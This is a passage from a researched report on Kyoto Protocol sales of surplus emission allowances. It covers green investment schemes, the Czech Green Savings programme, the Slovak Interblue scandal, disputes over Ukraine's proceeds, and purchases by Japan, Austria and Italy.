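"Hard" greening is spending on projects with measurable emission cuts, such as insulation or new boilers. "Soft" greening covers activities such as training, education and public campaigns, whose effect on emissions nobody can measure reliably. Soft greening can be useful, but Sharmina and colleagues warned that governments could misuse the money more easily. Hungary was the only country in their survey to exclude it. Ukraine planned to spend 25% of its revenue on soft greening.

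With hard greening, it is possible to calculate how much of a sale the scheme makes up for. The greening ratio is the number of tonnes cut with the proceeds for each allowance sold. If the seller spends all the proceeds on the scheme, the formula is:

greening ratio = price per AAU ÷ scheme money per tonne cut

If an AAU sells for €10 and the scheme spends €100 per tonne cut, each allowance sold pays to cut a tenth of a tonne, while the buyer can emit a whole tonne more. To fully offset the sale at that price, the scheme would have to cut emissions for €10 a tonne.

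The result depends heavily on how many years of savings one counts. Suppose a €7,500 grant pays for insulation that cuts a house's emissions by 5 tonnes a year.

| Years of savings counted | Tonnes cut | Scheme money per tonne | Greening ratio at €10 per AAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | €500 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 75 | €100 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 150 | €50 | 0.20 |

The ratio also depends on how much of the bill the grant covers. If the owner pays half the cost and the scheme is credited with all the savings, the ratio looks twice as good as it would if the scheme had paid the full cost.

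Sharmina and colleagues considered a ratio of 1 ideal but warned against insisting on it, especially if savings after 2012 did not count. Under such a rule, only investments that pay for themselves within a few years would qualify, and owners tend to make those without help. The cuts would then fail the test of additionality, which requires that a reduction would not have happened without the payment. Sharmina and colleagues divide this test into three parts: legal (no law already requires the project), financial (no other subsidy pays for the same cut) and environmental (the climate benefit is new).

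Deep renovation of old buildings passes the test more easily, but it costs more per tonne. A government that wants additional cuts may therefore have to accept a low ratio, with most of the allowances it sells not offset by cuts.

### Hungary

Hungary's parliament passed the region's first GIS law in June 2007, and the government had the detailed rules in place by the end of that year. In September 2008 the environment ministry announced the sale of 2 million AAUs to Belgium, and a sale of 6 million to Spain followed in November. Sharmina and colleagues report that the deals made public that autumn fetched more than €10 per AAU, so Hungary would have earned more than €80 million from these two sales.

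On paper, the Hungarian scheme was the most careful in the region. The proceeds went directly into a special account at the environment ministry and were to fund only work that went beyond legal requirements and that other subsidies did not cover. Sharmina, Ürge-Vorsatz and Feiler (2008), in *Green Investment Scheme*, describe the scheme as a complement to existing programmes, for projects that other policies supported weakly. For small projects, officials would calculate the savings from the EU's building energy certificates and make random checks. Large projects had to follow an international standard for measuring greenhouse gases, and international auditors would review the whole scheme every year.

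The timing rules were also sensible. Savings in buildings counted until 2020, so the scheme could support renovations that take many years to pay off, while savings from other projects counted only until the end of 2012. Hungary planned to calculate its greening ratio from the results rather than promise one in advance.

The results are much less clear than the rules. In a June 2011 notice, Hungary's Ministry of National Development (2011) stated that the country had used all the revenue for climate protection, but the ministry did not report how much had been spent or how many tonnes of emissions this had cut. For illustration, spending €80 million at €100 per tonne would cut emissions by 0.8 million tonnes, whereas the two sales allowed Belgium and Spain to emit 8 million tonnes more.

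Some of the money may have gone to cover budget shortfalls instead. Because of low financial discipline and serious budget problems in the region, Sharmina and colleagues urged governments to use accounts that could legally pay only for green investment. Hungary had such an account, which makes diversion less likely. The ministry's assurance is further evidence against diversion, but it comes from the government that spent the money and is not conclusive without published financial accounts.

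Heřmanská (2011), in the Czech master's thesis *Implementace projektu Green Investment Scheme v České republice*, mentions a March 2010 scandal in which the Hungarian government had resold carbon units that it should have collected and destroyed. That trade was separate from Hungary's GIS sales, but it shows that good rules for one kind of unit did not guarantee careful handling of another.

### The Czech Republic

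The Czech scheme was much larger and is better documented, thanks partly to the country's Supreme Audit Office (NKÚ). NKÚ's *Prodej přebytku jednotek přiděleného množství emisí (Assigned Amount Units)* (2011) covers the sales and the spending up to early 2011. Czech law assigned the revenue to the State Environmental Fund, a public body that gives environmental grants, and allowed the fund to spend it only on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The government expected to have about 150 million spare AAUs. It kept a reserve, set aside a few million for Joint Implementation projects and offered 100 million for sale.

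By the end of 2010 it had sold 85.75 million in eleven contracts. Heřmanská lists the buyers.

| Buyer | Date | Million AAUs |
|---|---|---|
| NEDO, a Japanese public agency for energy and industrial technology | Spring 2009 | 40.00 |
| Mitsui, a Japanese trading company | September 2009 | 20.00 |
| Spain | October 2009 | 5.00 |
| Austria | October 2009 | 3.50 |
| Mitsui, five more contracts | March–December 2010 | 15.25 |
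| Two carbon funds managed by the World Bank | May 2010 | 2.00 |
| Total | | 85.75 |

Japanese buyers took 88% of the total. Heřmanská estimates that about 225 million AAUs were traded worldwide between late 2008 and December 2010, so the Czech share was 38%. NKÚ found that the average price was close to the planned €10, which implies an income of about €860 million, or 21 billion koruna at the rate of about 25 koruna to the euro implied by the government's plan.

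#### The Green Savings programme

The money went into the Green Savings programme (Zelená úsporám), which opened in April 2009. It gave grants for insulating homes, building new houses that need very little heating, and installing biomass boilers, heat pumps and solar water heaters. Owners who insulated a family house to a high standard could get 1,950 koruna (about €78) per square metre of floor area, up to half the cost.

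The programme started slowly, and the government changed the rules to attract applicants. In late summer 2009 it raised the grant for high-standard insulation to 2,200 koruna, dropped the cap at half the cost, and admitted the prefabricated concrete apartment blocks that it had at first excluded from insulation grants. In June 2010 it opened the programme to public buildings, with a budget of up to 4 billion koruna. Heřmanská criticises that decision because the government had promised the money to housing and the extra demand helped exhaust the funds.

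Planners had expected up to 250,000 applications. The fund had received only 78,774 when it stopped accepting them in October 2010, but it already faced a large deficit because grants were larger on average than planned. The plan implied about 100,000 koruna per application (25 billion koruna for 250,000 applications). By November 2012, the fund had paid 19.0 billion koruna on 72,762 applications, or about 261,000 koruna each, according to the Czech government's *Nová Zelená úsporám* (2012), a set of slides on the programme's successor. Part of the difference comes from apartment blocks and public buildings, where one application could cover many households or a whole school.

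Payment was also slow. The government slides show that the fund paid about 17 of the 19 billion koruna in the two years before November 2012. So by late 2010 it had paid only about 2 billion, although the country had already sold AAUs worth around 21 billion. *Výroční zpráva 2011* (State Environmental Fund of the Czech Republic, 2012) reports that households had received more than 10.6 billion koruna by the end of 2011. The government closed the deficit that year, and by November 2012 it had money for every valid application.

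#### What the programme saved

The Czech government planned to use the proceeds from 100 million AAUs to cut emissions by 18.2 million tonnes over 15 years. (NKÚ prints the figure as 18.2 tonnes, evidently omitting "million".) That is a greening ratio of 0.18, at a cost of about €55 per tonne. Czech officials had earlier aimed for a higher ratio, which Sharmina and colleagues put at between 1:3 and 1:4, meaning that the sale of three or four AAUs would fund a one-tonne cut.

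For a long time, the fund had no running check on the programme's progress against this plan. It collected figures on carbon savings once a year for its annual report. It had also bought a computer system for 9.6 million koruna, under a contract that required the system to calculate the expected carbon savings and the greening ratio. NKÚ found that the system could do neither and that the fund had paid the full price anyway.

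Inspections were also rare. The contracts with the buyers required the fund to check at least 5% of the projects it supported. By the end of 2010 the environment minister had approved 35,433 applications, which would have meant about 1,770 checks, but the fund had made 21. NKÚ warned that if later checks led recipients to repay their grants, the money might come back too late for the fund to spend it on other projects.

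A proper attempt to measure savings began in 2012, again because the buyers had demanded it. Valentová, Karásek and Knápek analysed the results in *Green Investment Scheme*. Inspectors made 209 visits to 125 projects and compared the expected savings with energy bills. They could verify the carbon savings of only 80 of these projects, because the others lacked the necessary data. That is about one verified project for every 900 applications the fund had paid by November 2012.

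According to the preliminary analysis, actual savings differed from calculated savings for several reasons. Some residents changed how warm they kept their homes. This is a familiar problem with insulation grants, because a household that can heat its home more cheaply may choose a warmer home over a lower bill. Some buildings also had a new use, and the quality of the work and the methods of calculating savings varied.

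Costs also differ by project type, so Karásek and Pavlica (2016) evaluated insulation, low-energy houses, biomass boilers, solar heating and heat pumps separately in *Green Investment Scheme*. The planning figures allow a rough estimate of the cost per tonne for the whole programme.

| Assumption | Tonnes cut over 15 years | Cost per tonne | Greening ratio at €10 per AAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each koruna saved as much as planned | 13.9 million | €55 | 0.18 |
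| Each application saved as much as planned | 5.3 million | €144 | 0.07 |

The lower row is probably too pessimistic, since the average project was larger than planned. Both rows may be too optimistic in another way, because they include any savings that would have happened anyway.

### Whether greening repaired the sales

Greening offset only a small part of the emissions that the Czech sales allowed. The AAUs let buyers emit up to 86 million tonnes more. At 0.07 to 0.18 tonnes cut per AAU sold, spending the proceeds would cut 6 to 16 million tonnes over 15 years. The sales may have added less than 86 million tonnes, because buyers could have used the plentiful project credits from developing countries instead. But even if the sales added only half that amount, the programme did not offset it.

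Supporters can reply that the ratio undervalues work on buildings. Insulation can last much longer than 15 years, and a poor renovation makes a better one uneconomic for decades. Better insulation also lowers bills and improves health and comfort. These are good reasons to spend public money on housing, but they do less to justify selling allowances, because making a flat warmer does not offset emissions in Japan.

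Doubts about additionality weaken the case further, more so in the Czech Republic than in Hungary. Czech owners could apply after finishing the work, provided they finished it after the programme opened, and some would surely have insulated their homes without a grant. Sharmina and colleagues estimate that 37% of emissions from buildings in the region could be avoided at a profit. This suggests that the programmes could achieve large cuts, but also that owners might eventually have made many of those cuts without grants.

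Savings after 2012 may also bring no extra benefit to the climate. Sharmina and colleagues suggested that EU governments should prefer to buy AAUs from other EU members, because the resulting projects would help the Union meet its later climate targets. That would help the EU's budget, but if the Union only just meets those targets, each tonne saved in a Czech house allows someone else in the EU to emit one more.

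Delay also did some damage, though the buyers were partly responsible. A buyer could use its AAUs for emissions in 2008–2012, but most of the savings came later. Buyers wanted the Czech government to spend the money by the end of 2012. Sharmina and colleagues had warned against such deadlines because a new programme needs time to grow and a rushed government may fund worse projects. The Czech experience supports their warning. The government loosened its rules to raise demand quickly, then ran out of money and had to stop taking applications.

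The stronger argument for greening is that by November 2012 the Czech fund had paid out the equivalent of about nine tenths of what the 2009 and 2010 sales would have brought in at €10 per AAU. Sellers elsewhere misused their proceeds, whereas NKÚ's serious criticisms of the Czech fund concern waste, procurement and poor checks. The programme also outlasted Kyoto. Sunderland (2019) traces the Czech practice of spending carbon revenue on energy efficiency back to Green Savings, and the government planned a successor for 2013–2020 with 28 billion koruna from auctions of EU carbon allowances.

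Greening also raised the price. Despite the glut, the Czech Republic got about €10 per AAU, because buyers wanted AAUs that came with a credible greening programme and few countries could offer one. Heřmanská attributes the Czech success to better administration and experience with Joint Implementation projects. The AAUs cost the seller nothing, so almost the whole price was in effect a payment for the programme. Without the greening condition, Japan could probably have bought the same right to emit for far less, and Czech households would have received little or nothing.

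## Slovakia and Ukraine: sales that ended in scandal

The Czech Republic got about €10 for each AAU because buyers trusted its greening programme. Slovakia sold 15 million AAUs in November 2008 for €5.05 each, to a company that resold them within two weeks for €8.20 each. Ukraine sold its AAUs for about €10 each, mostly to Japan, but politicians and prosecutors spent the next six years arguing over where the money had gone.

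### The Interblue sale

Interblue Group, a company registered in Washington State, bought the Slovak AAUs. Its address was an unattended lock-up garage, according to *The €45m ‘crime’ with no perps* (Balogová, 2011). The fullest account of the deal is *Uznesenie* (Krajská prokuratúra v Bratislave, 2025), the decision with which the Bratislava regional prosecutor's office ended a fraud case against two former environment ministry officials and an informal adviser to the minister. The prosecutor thought that the evidence supported the charges, but no court tested it, so the account of what the three did remains an accusation. The dates and prices are more reliable because they come from letters and contracts in the case file.

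According to the prosecutor, Japanese companies approached the ministry in February 2008, hoping to buy AAUs directly for about €10 each. The officials never asked them for a price. Before a meeting in April, one official told a Japanese delegation that it would have 30 minutes, and the delegation replied that this might be a reason to break off the talks.

The people behind Interblue had a much warmer reception. Their first letter asking about AAUs is dated 11 June 2008, but the ministry's reply inviting an offer is dated 10 June. The prosecutor took this as a sign that the two sides had arranged the deal in advance. Interblue was founded on 12 June, offered €4.95 per AAU later that month and raised its offer to €5.05 in July. A Czech deputy environment minister, who had asked to meet the Slovak officials that July, testified that he told them his country expected at least €10 per AAU.

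One official compared the offers for the minister but left out those from the Japanese companies. The ministry took the sale to the cabinet in October, and the minister, Ján Chrbet, signed the contract on 13 November. By then the adviser was working for Interblue and had told the Japanese side that Slovakia would sell only through that company. They accepted this because they believed it was the government's decision.

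On 25 November Interblue resold all 15 million AAUs. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, names the buyer as Asuka Green Investment, which paid €123 million. The Japanese company that had originally wanted the AAUs then bought them for €9.50 each.

Witnesses disagreed about why the price was so low. Interblue's director testified that Slovakia had to sell quickly because its AAUs would expire at the end of 2008, but a Swiss climate official testified that they had no expiry date. The minister who signed the contract said his staff had presented Interblue's offer as the best and that nobody had told him about the Japanese talks. One of the two accused officials largely confirmed the prosecutor's account, saying that the talks with other buyers were a formality meant to put them off.

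### What Slovakia gave up

The loss depends on the price that Slovakia could have got instead.

| Price used for comparison | € per AAU | Revenue from 15 million AAUs (€ million) | Revenue forgone (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia's sale to Interblue | 5.05 | 75.75 | – |
| Interblue's resale | 8.20 | 123.00 | 47.25 |
| Price paid by the final Japanese buyer | 9.50 | 142.50 | 66.75 |
| Czech average in 2009 | 9.70 | 145.50 | 69.75 |
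| Direct sale at the price the Japanese reportedly had in mind | 10.00 | 150.00 | 74.25 |

The prosecutor used €47.25 million as the minimum damage. It is the safest figure, because a buyer paid that much more for the same AAUs twelve days later. The two intermediaries took €66.75 million between them, 47% of what the final buyer paid. A press estimate of up to €75 million, in The Slovak Spectator's *More rot in the Environment Ministry*, matches the bottom row.

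The higher figures assume a sale that Slovakia had not prepared. The US Embassy Bratislava cable *FICO CALLS FOR END TO CO2 PERMITS DEAL* (2009) reports Japanese officials' account of an earlier attempt to buy, in 2006 and 2007. NEDO, the agency that later bought Czech AAUs, wanted a written commitment to spend the proceeds on environmental projects before it would discuss a transfer, and the talks never got past that step. Japan's embassy also denied a newspaper report that could be read as saying it had offered a specific price. Given NEDO's condition, part of the €10 would have been a payment for greening, as in the Czech sales. Slovakia could probably have met the condition, since it later spent millions of euros on insulating apartment blocks anyway.

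The Interblue contract did not require Slovakia to spend the proceeds on green projects, but it offered a bonus of €1 per AAU, or €15 million, if Slovakia did so by the end of 2009. Even with the bonus, Slovakia would have received only €6.05 per AAU. Interblue never paid the bonus, arguing that Slovakia had failed to present a valid green investment scheme. According to SITA's *Prosecution dismisses motion against Interblue Group*, the company ceased to exist at the end of December 2009 without telling the ministry.

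The contract also gave Interblue an option to buy another 35 million AAUs at €5.05. At its own resale price of €8.20, the company could have made a further €110 million.

### Dismissals, lawsuits and an expired deadline

Prime Minister Robert Fico dismissed Chrbet in May 2009. Laca's *Slovak PM to sack minister over carbon emission deal* reports that he was the sixth minister to leave that cabinet over suspected graft. Fico still defended the contract until August, when he conceded that he opposed it. The US embassy credited the press and the opposition with this change, because the European Commission was watching the case but planned no formal action. Chrbet's successor, Viliam Turský, lost the post for failing to end the contract. The next minister, Jozef Medveď, declared it void.

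Getting money back was harder. In December 2010 a new environment minister, József Nagy, gave up on the €15 million bonus because he saw no chance of payment, and filed a criminal complaint instead. Prosecutors rejected the complaint in 2011. Balogová reports that they did not think a highly disadvantageous contract proved that Interblue had meant to defraud the state.

Interblue Group (Europe), a Swiss company that claimed to be the original firm's successor, then sued the Slovak ministry in 2016 for €34.6 million. It lost in the district court in 2020, on appeal in 2022 and finally in the Supreme Court, which awarded the ministry more than €2 million in costs, according to TASR's *Taraba* (2025). Those costs are the only known award to Slovakia from the affair.

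Police charged the two officials and the adviser in October 2022, almost 14 years after the sale. Under the law in force at the time of the deal, the state had until December 2028 to prosecute. A milder criminal code took effect in August 2024 and halved the limitation period to ten years, which moved the deadline to December 2018. The regional prosecutor's office in Bratislava therefore ended the case in May 2025, without any finding on whether the accused were guilty.

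Slovakia eventually found another buyer. In August 2013 the government said it would sell 7 million AAUs to Spain, after planning to sell 27 million (The Slovak Spectator, 2013).

### How much Ukraine sold

Ukraine's first large sale was to Japan in 2009. According to Oliphant, Japan paid $375 million for 30 million AAUs, or $12.50 each, and the Ukrainian government hoped to earn $2 billion or more in all. More sales to Japan followed in 2010.

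Ukraine also negotiated with companies. BusinessGreen's *Ukrainian government in biggest ever permit sell-off* describes advanced talks on more than 150 million AAUs with the Japanese investment bank Nomura, Dighton Carbon and Tawhaki International. The article values the AAUs at $3.5 billion, or about $23 each, nearly twice what Japan had paid. Dighton was to take 100 million and Tawhaki 50 million. By September 2010 Ukraine had cancelled both deals because of concerns about resale and secrecy, partly prompted by the Interblue affair. The head of its National Environmental Investment Agency announced he would sell only to governments.

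Sources differ on how many AAUs Ukraine sold. The National Ecological Centre of Ukraine's *Review of funds expenditure obtained under the international emissions trading in Ukraine* gives 47 million for 2009–2012, sold at about €10 each for a total of €470 million. A Bloomberg report of March 2012, reprinted in The Moscow Times as *More Ukraine Carbon Trade*, gives more than 100 million AAUs.

Either figure is consistent with the official accounts. They show that Ukraine gave up about 604 million AAUs, but UNFCCC's *Final compilation and accounting report for Ukraine for the first commitment period* (2017) does not separate direct sales from conversions into project credits and any cancellations.

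The revenue supports the lower figure. *Ukraine to return unspent AAU cash to Japan* (Garside, 2016) puts sales to Japanese buyers at about 44 million AAUs, for which Ukraine received about €440 million, or €10 each. Under the lower figure, other buyers took about 3 million AAUs. If Ukraine had sold 100 million for €470 million, the average price would have been below €5, roughly half what Japan paid for the first 30 million.

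The higher figure may include deals that fell through or AAUs that became project credits. Lists of trades did contain such errors. In September 2010 a list kept for the UN Environment Programme showed 470 million AAUs sold worldwide. Its compilers then removed five Ukrainian deals, three that they had counted twice and two that Ukraine had cancelled, which reduced the total to 190 million.

### Where Ukraine's money went

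Ukraine's duty to spend the proceeds on environmental projects came from its agreements with Japan, though some press reports describe it as a Kyoto rule.

Yulia Tymoshenko was prime minister when the first payments arrived. She lost the presidential election of early 2010 to Viktor Yanukovych, and in April prosecutors under the new government opened a criminal case over 2.3 billion hryvnia ($290 million) of Kyoto money, as Kyiv Post reported. The sum was about 77% of the proceeds from the 2009 sale. An audit published in October alleged that senior officials had used the money to hide gaps in the national pension fund. The new prime minister, Mykola Azarov, suggested in The Moscow Times' *Ukraine investigates alleged 290m misuse by Tymoshenko government* that much of the money had paid for Tymoshenko's election campaign.

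Tymoshenko denied wrongdoing. In October 2011 a court jailed her in a separate case, for abuse of office over a gas contract with Russia. Many observers considered that trial political. No court is known to have found that she misused the Kyoto money.

Some evidence suggests that the money had left its account. In January 2011, shortly before a visit to Japan, Yanukovych said that his government had restored it, according to Technology Networks' *Kyoto money recovered*. This is weak evidence against Tymoshenko, because he had an interest in blaming his rival. It is stronger evidence about his own government, which was responsible for what happened to the money next if it was back in the account in 2011.

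Very little of the money had reached finished projects by then. According to the National Ecological Centre of Ukraine, the government had approved 363 projects by December 2011 and completed 37, which cost about €3.5 million. These 37 cut emissions by 2,737 tonnes a year, or about 41,000 tonnes over 15 years. That is less than one tonne for every thousand AAUs sold.

The centre also criticised the projects as far too expensive, since the 987 proposals would cost an average of €1,373 per tonne of annual savings. Spread over 15 years, though, this is about €92 per tonne, within the range estimated for the Czech programme. Ukraine's greening failed mainly because little of the work was done.

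New accusations followed against Yanukovych's side and then against the government that replaced it in 2014. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine returns 2.5 million euros in unspent ‘green investments’ to Japan* covers two of them:

- Prosecutors accused Yuriy Ivanyushchenko, a former member of parliament and ally of Yanukovych, of embezzling €16 million. An appeals court closed the case in February 2016 because the prosecutors had failed to act on it.
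- In December 2015 an obscure company won a 480 million hryvnia ($17.8 million) tender for LED street lighting. Critics said that it looked like a shell company, and the authorities suspended the deal and opened an investigation.

The refund to Japan is better established. Ukraine was supposed to return any money it had not spent by 2012, but postponed repayment three times. Yanukovych's government had told Japan that it had spent everything. In January 2016 the acting ecology minister announced that a later audit had found €20 million left over. Japan let Ukraine keep €15 million for energy saving and renovating underground trains, and asked for the other €5 million back. By late February Ukraine had sent half of that.

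The full refund would be about 1% of what Japan had paid. A previous ecology minister had warned that Japan was ready to end the cooperation and that Ukraine would then have to return all the money, according to Kyiv Post's *Japan intends to terminate cooperation with Ukraine under Kyoto Protocol*.

### What secrecy made possible

Governments negotiated AAU sales in private and usually kept the prices confidential. A seller that gives one buyer a discount has a commercial reason to hide it from the next, but confidentiality also keeps the seller's own parliament and voters from judging the price. Slovakia held no tender or auction, and the minister refused to disclose what Interblue had paid, according to Transparency International's *Emission Trading Scandal in Slovakia*. In May 2009, six months after the sale, Reuters was still reporting that the contract covered 10 million AAUs, when it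 actually covered 15 million.

The public accounts did not show the terms of a sale. *True-up period assessment report* (Pieters, 2017) lists what Ukraine had to report about its registry. The list includes the quantities of each type of unit and the accounts and registries at either end of a transfer, but not prices or contracts. The entry for Slovakia's 15 million AAUs would therefore have been the same whether they sold at €5.05 or €10. Interblue's option on another 35 million would not have appeared, because no units had moved.

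Secrecy did more harm where a few officials controlled the sale. In February 2008 one of the two accused Slovak officials drafted a directive that would have given the two of them sole control of AAU sales. The minister at the time rejected it in favour of a commission that would include other departments and an industry association. According to the prosecutor, the two officials controlled the sale anyway, excluded the ministry's emissions trading specialists and never gave the ministry's lawyers the contract to review.

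Using an intermediary was less of a problem in itself, since the Czech government also sold to a trading company, Mitsui, and still got close to the planned price. Interblue, by contrast, had no capital of its own and no trading record. Ukraine's decision to sell only to governments would have kept out a company like Interblue, but it could not prevent misuse of the proceeds. Ukraine's disputed money came from a sale to Japan at a good price.

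Japan had more control over that money than most buyers had, since it had approved the types of project and could demand a refund. But it had already received its AAUs, and it depended on Ukraine's government to report how much of the money was left.

The UN did suspend Ukraine from trading in October 2011, but this was because its system for estimating emissions had too little data, especially on land use and forests (UNFCCC, *Final Decision*, 2011). The enforcement committee restored Ukraine's right to trade on 9 March 2012, after it had submitted a plan and updated reports, according to Climate Case Chart, a database of climate litigation. Kyoto's rules gave the committee no say over how Ukraine spent the €470 million.

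## Japan, Austria and Italy: why buyers held back and what they paid

Governments that needed AAUs could choose among sellers with billions of surplus units, and the scandals in Slovakia and Ukraine gave them reason to choose carefully. They bought at least 400 million AAUs in direct deals, at prices from perhaps €0.24 to €14 each. Doubts about hot air influenced which sellers they dealt with and what they asked for in return, but the recession and the supply of project credits did more to limit how much they bought.

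### Reasons for reluctance

Buying hot air was hard to defend to voters because it cost public money and did not require the buyer to cut its own emissions. Governments usually kept the price secret, and in Japan this was official policy. A 2013 budget review by Japan's Ministry of the Environment, *平成２５年行政事業レビューシート*, omits the price per credit on the grounds that publishing it might interfere with purchases, although the government had signed no new contracts for two years.

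Bad publicity could also defeat the purpose of buying. *State and Trends of the Carbon Market 2010*, a World Bank report (Kossoy and Ambrosi, 2010), mentions buyers who feared that their good-faith efforts to comply would backfire. The report suggests that sellers could borrow from existing climate funds, carry out the green projects first and repay the loans from later AAU sales, so that buyers would pay for work they could inspect.

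The rule that trading must be "supplemental" to domestic action had less influence, because Kyoto attached no number to it. The EU capped the use of foreign credits in its carbon market at half of companies' combined reductions below 2005 levels over 2008–2020. Japan's government planned to buy only enough to cover the shortfall left after the greatest possible effort at home, which it estimated at 1.6% of base-year emissions, or about 100 million tonnes over five years. Both limits applied to foreign credits in general, so neither gave buyers a reason to prefer project credits to hot air.

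Distrust affected which sellers buyers chose. Ukraine was one of the two main sellers in 2009 but lost its lead in 2010, and the next edition of the World Bank report suggests that stories of misused money were the reason. Estonia took about half of the market that year. Greening had a smaller effect on price, with buyers in 2009 paying only €1–2 more per AAU for a credible promise. Most deals that year were at about €10, while a few without a clear greening plan were at €8–9.

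The largest barrier was that the EU's carbon market, whose companies were the biggest group of potential buyers, did not accept AAUs. Kossoy and Ambrosi expected EU companies to use 540 million foreign credits in 2008–2012, or 44% of demand from all governments and companies. These companies had contracts for about 1.5 billion project credits, many of which would never be delivered, but none for AAUs. Japanese companies, which could use AAUs, had bought an estimated 54 million by then. The EU's rule probably limited direct sales of hot air more than any government's concern for its reputation did.

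### Japan

Japan had promised to cut emissions 6% below the base year, but in fiscal year 2007 they were 9% above it. *NEDO's Activities for Kyoto Mechanisms Credit Acquisition Programme* (Yoshioka, 2009), a presentation by an official of NEDO, the state buying agency, breaks down the resulting gap. Forests would cover 3.8% of base-year emissions and foreign credits 1.6%, leaving 9.6% to cut at home. A temporary shutdown of nuclear power plants accounted for about half of that 9.6%.

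NEDO had three ways to get credits. It could buy directly from projects in developing countries, which was cheap but risky and yielded small amounts. It could buy from traders, who charged more but could offer guarantees. Or it could buy AAUs, which were cheap and available in bulk, and whose risk NEDO rated as medium. In March 2009 it signed Ukrainian and Czech contracts for a total of 70 million AAUs, less than two weeks apart. All its contracts for project credits since 2006 totaled 25 million.

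Each deal required a memorandum between the governments, guidelines for greening and a purchase agreement. Hungary signed its memorandum in December 2007, before either Ukraine or the Czech Republic, but was still negotiating the guidelines and purchase agreement in September 2009. Sellers had to submit their projects for Japan's approval, report every year and either pay for an outside audit or accept one arranged under the agreement. NEDO could also inspect projects on site.

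Japan also wanted the money to help its own exporters. International Business Times' *Governments keep hunting for cheap CO2 credits*, a Reuters report from early 2009, cites sources close to the Ukrainian talks as saying that Japan was asking for projects built by Japanese companies. NEDO's *平成２４年度 事業原簿（ファクトシート）* (2013), a project fact sheet, reports that about two thirds of its money in Ukraine went to Japanese technology such as hybrid cars, heat pumps and water treatment. NEDO counted the return of this money to Japan as a benefit of the programme. Using Japanese companies gave Japan a stronger interest in seeing the projects finished, but it also narrowed the choice of suppliers and may have raised the cost of each tonne cut.

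By 2013 NEDO had contracted to buy 97.5 million credits of all kinds, close to its goal of 100 million. The programme's budget was ¥160 billion, or about ¥1,640 (€12 at the exchange rate in Yoshioka's presentation) per credit. The AAUs cost less, at about €10 each.

#### What the companies bought

Japanese companies bought far more credits than the government did. Under a voluntary plan run by Keidanren, the main business federation, 34 industrial sectors had promised to stabilise their carbon dioxide emissions from energy. They could use foreign credits to do so. Power companies alone announced purchases of 250 million credits, most of them from projects. Companies could also buy AAUs to resell to the Japanese government.

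As AAU prices fell, some companies could profit by swapping project credits for AAUs. In late 2010 a project credit sold for about €12 and an AAU for €5–7. A Japanese power company could sell its project credits to a European company, replace them with AAUs and keep the difference of €5–7 per tonne. Kossoy and Ambrosi had heard rumours of such swaps in early 2010 but thought them unlikely, partly because of the risk to reputation. A year later the World Bank described them as a profitable opportunity. Any such swap would have let hot air indirectly ease the limits on European companies, even though the EU's market did not accept AAUs.

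#### How much of the target the credits covered

Japan's government published its final emission figures in April 2014. The table combines data from the National Institute for Environmental Studies (NIES, 2014) with credit figures from the Ministry of the Environment and converts them into five-year totals.

| | Share of base-year emissions | Million tonnes, 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions above the base year | +1.4% | +88 |
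| Forests and other sinks | −3.9% | −244 |
| Credits bought by the government | −1.5% | −97 |
| Credits bought by power companies | −4.4% | −275 |
| Result | −8.4% | −528 |
| Target | −6.0% | −378 |

Without foreign credits, Japan would have achieved only a 2.5% reduction and missed its target by about 220 million tonnes. Before counting forests, its emissions exceeded the target by about 466 million tonnes. The 70 million Ukrainian and Czech AAUs covered 15% of that excess, and all foreign credits together covered 80%.

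Critics in Japan objected to this way of complying. *日本の京都議定書第1約束期間の目標達成に際して* (2014), a press release from the climate campaign group Kiko Network, welcomed that Japan had kept an international agreement. But it pointed out that emissions had risen and that Japan had reached the target only by subtracting forest absorption and overseas credits. It called for a thorough revision of climate policy. The Japan Times' *Japan meets Kyoto goal via credit buys* (2013) reported that the 2009 recession had also helped. By fiscal year 2012, emissions were 6.5% above the base year.

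In hindsight, Japan bought too much. It beat its target by about 150 million tonnes, so it could have met it without any of the roughly 126 million AAUs its government and companies had contracted by early 2010. *Japan’s GHG Inventory with regard to First Commitment Period* (Sakai, 2016) gives a slightly larger emissions cut of 8.7%, which makes the excess larger. Officials could not have known this in March 2009, when the latest emission figures were far above the target and project credits were arriving late. They bought AAUs because these were the quickest insurance against missing the target.

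### Austria and Italy

Austria was more selective. In early 2009, Kommunalkredit, the bank that managed its purchases, planned to buy 5–10 million AAUs by 2012 and was negotiating with the Czech Republic, Poland, Latvia and Hungary. The bank's representative, Sascha Eichberger, told Reuters that Austria did not plan to talk to countries without clear greening plans and was not interested in Russia or Ukraine for the time being. In October 2009, Austria bought 3.5 million AAUs from the Czech Republic.

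The later accusations in Ukraine make this caution look sensible, but a country's record on paper was an imperfect guide. Hungary had the most careful rules in the region, yet during its negotiations with Austria it said that it might use its AAU revenue to reduce its budget deficit, according to a Point Carbon report cited in the same article. Japan meanwhile signed with Ukraine, relying on its right to approve projects and on the promised audits. Austria's approach avoided the worst seller but would have been difficult for Japan, which wanted at least ten times as many credits.

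Italy came to the market very late, when it had little need to be selective. Preliminary UN data from September 2015 showed that it had emitted 2.48 billion tonnes in 2008–2012 and might be up to 20.3 million AAUs short. It had until 18 November to cover any shortfall. In October, Poland agreed to sell it AAUs for 20 million złoty (€4.7 million), as Carbon Pulse reported.

Neither government disclosed how many AAUs Italy bought. Italy paid about 1 złoty (€0.24) per AAU if it bought enough to cover the whole possible shortfall, or about €0.47 if it bought only 10 million. Either price is a small fraction of what Japan had paid six years earlier.

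Poland promised to use the money to make at least a dozen schools more energy efficient. Czech planners had expected their own programme to cost €55 per tonne of emissions cut. At that rate, €4.7 million would cut about 85,000 tonnes, or about 4 tonnes for every thousand AAUs if Italy bought 20.3 million. At such a low price per AAU, greening could offset only a tiny fraction of the sale.

The sale could not have raised Italy's emissions in 2008–2012 either, because that period had ended almost three years earlier. Any harm would have come from governments expecting cheap units to be available at the end, which gave them less reason to cut emissions in time. Italy could settle its account for less than €5 million, which by 2015 would not have surprised anyone who had followed the market.

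### Prices and volumes

World Bank reports give the number of AAUs sold in 2008 and 2009. The table's figures for later periods are approximate because they are differences between running totals from Heřmanská and Point Carbon, whose counting methods may differ.

| Period | AAUs sold (million) | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 23 | €5–14 |
| 2009 | 155 | mostly about €10 |
| 2010 | about 47 | €5–7 |
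| January 2011 to September 2012 | about 89 | below €1 by 2012 |

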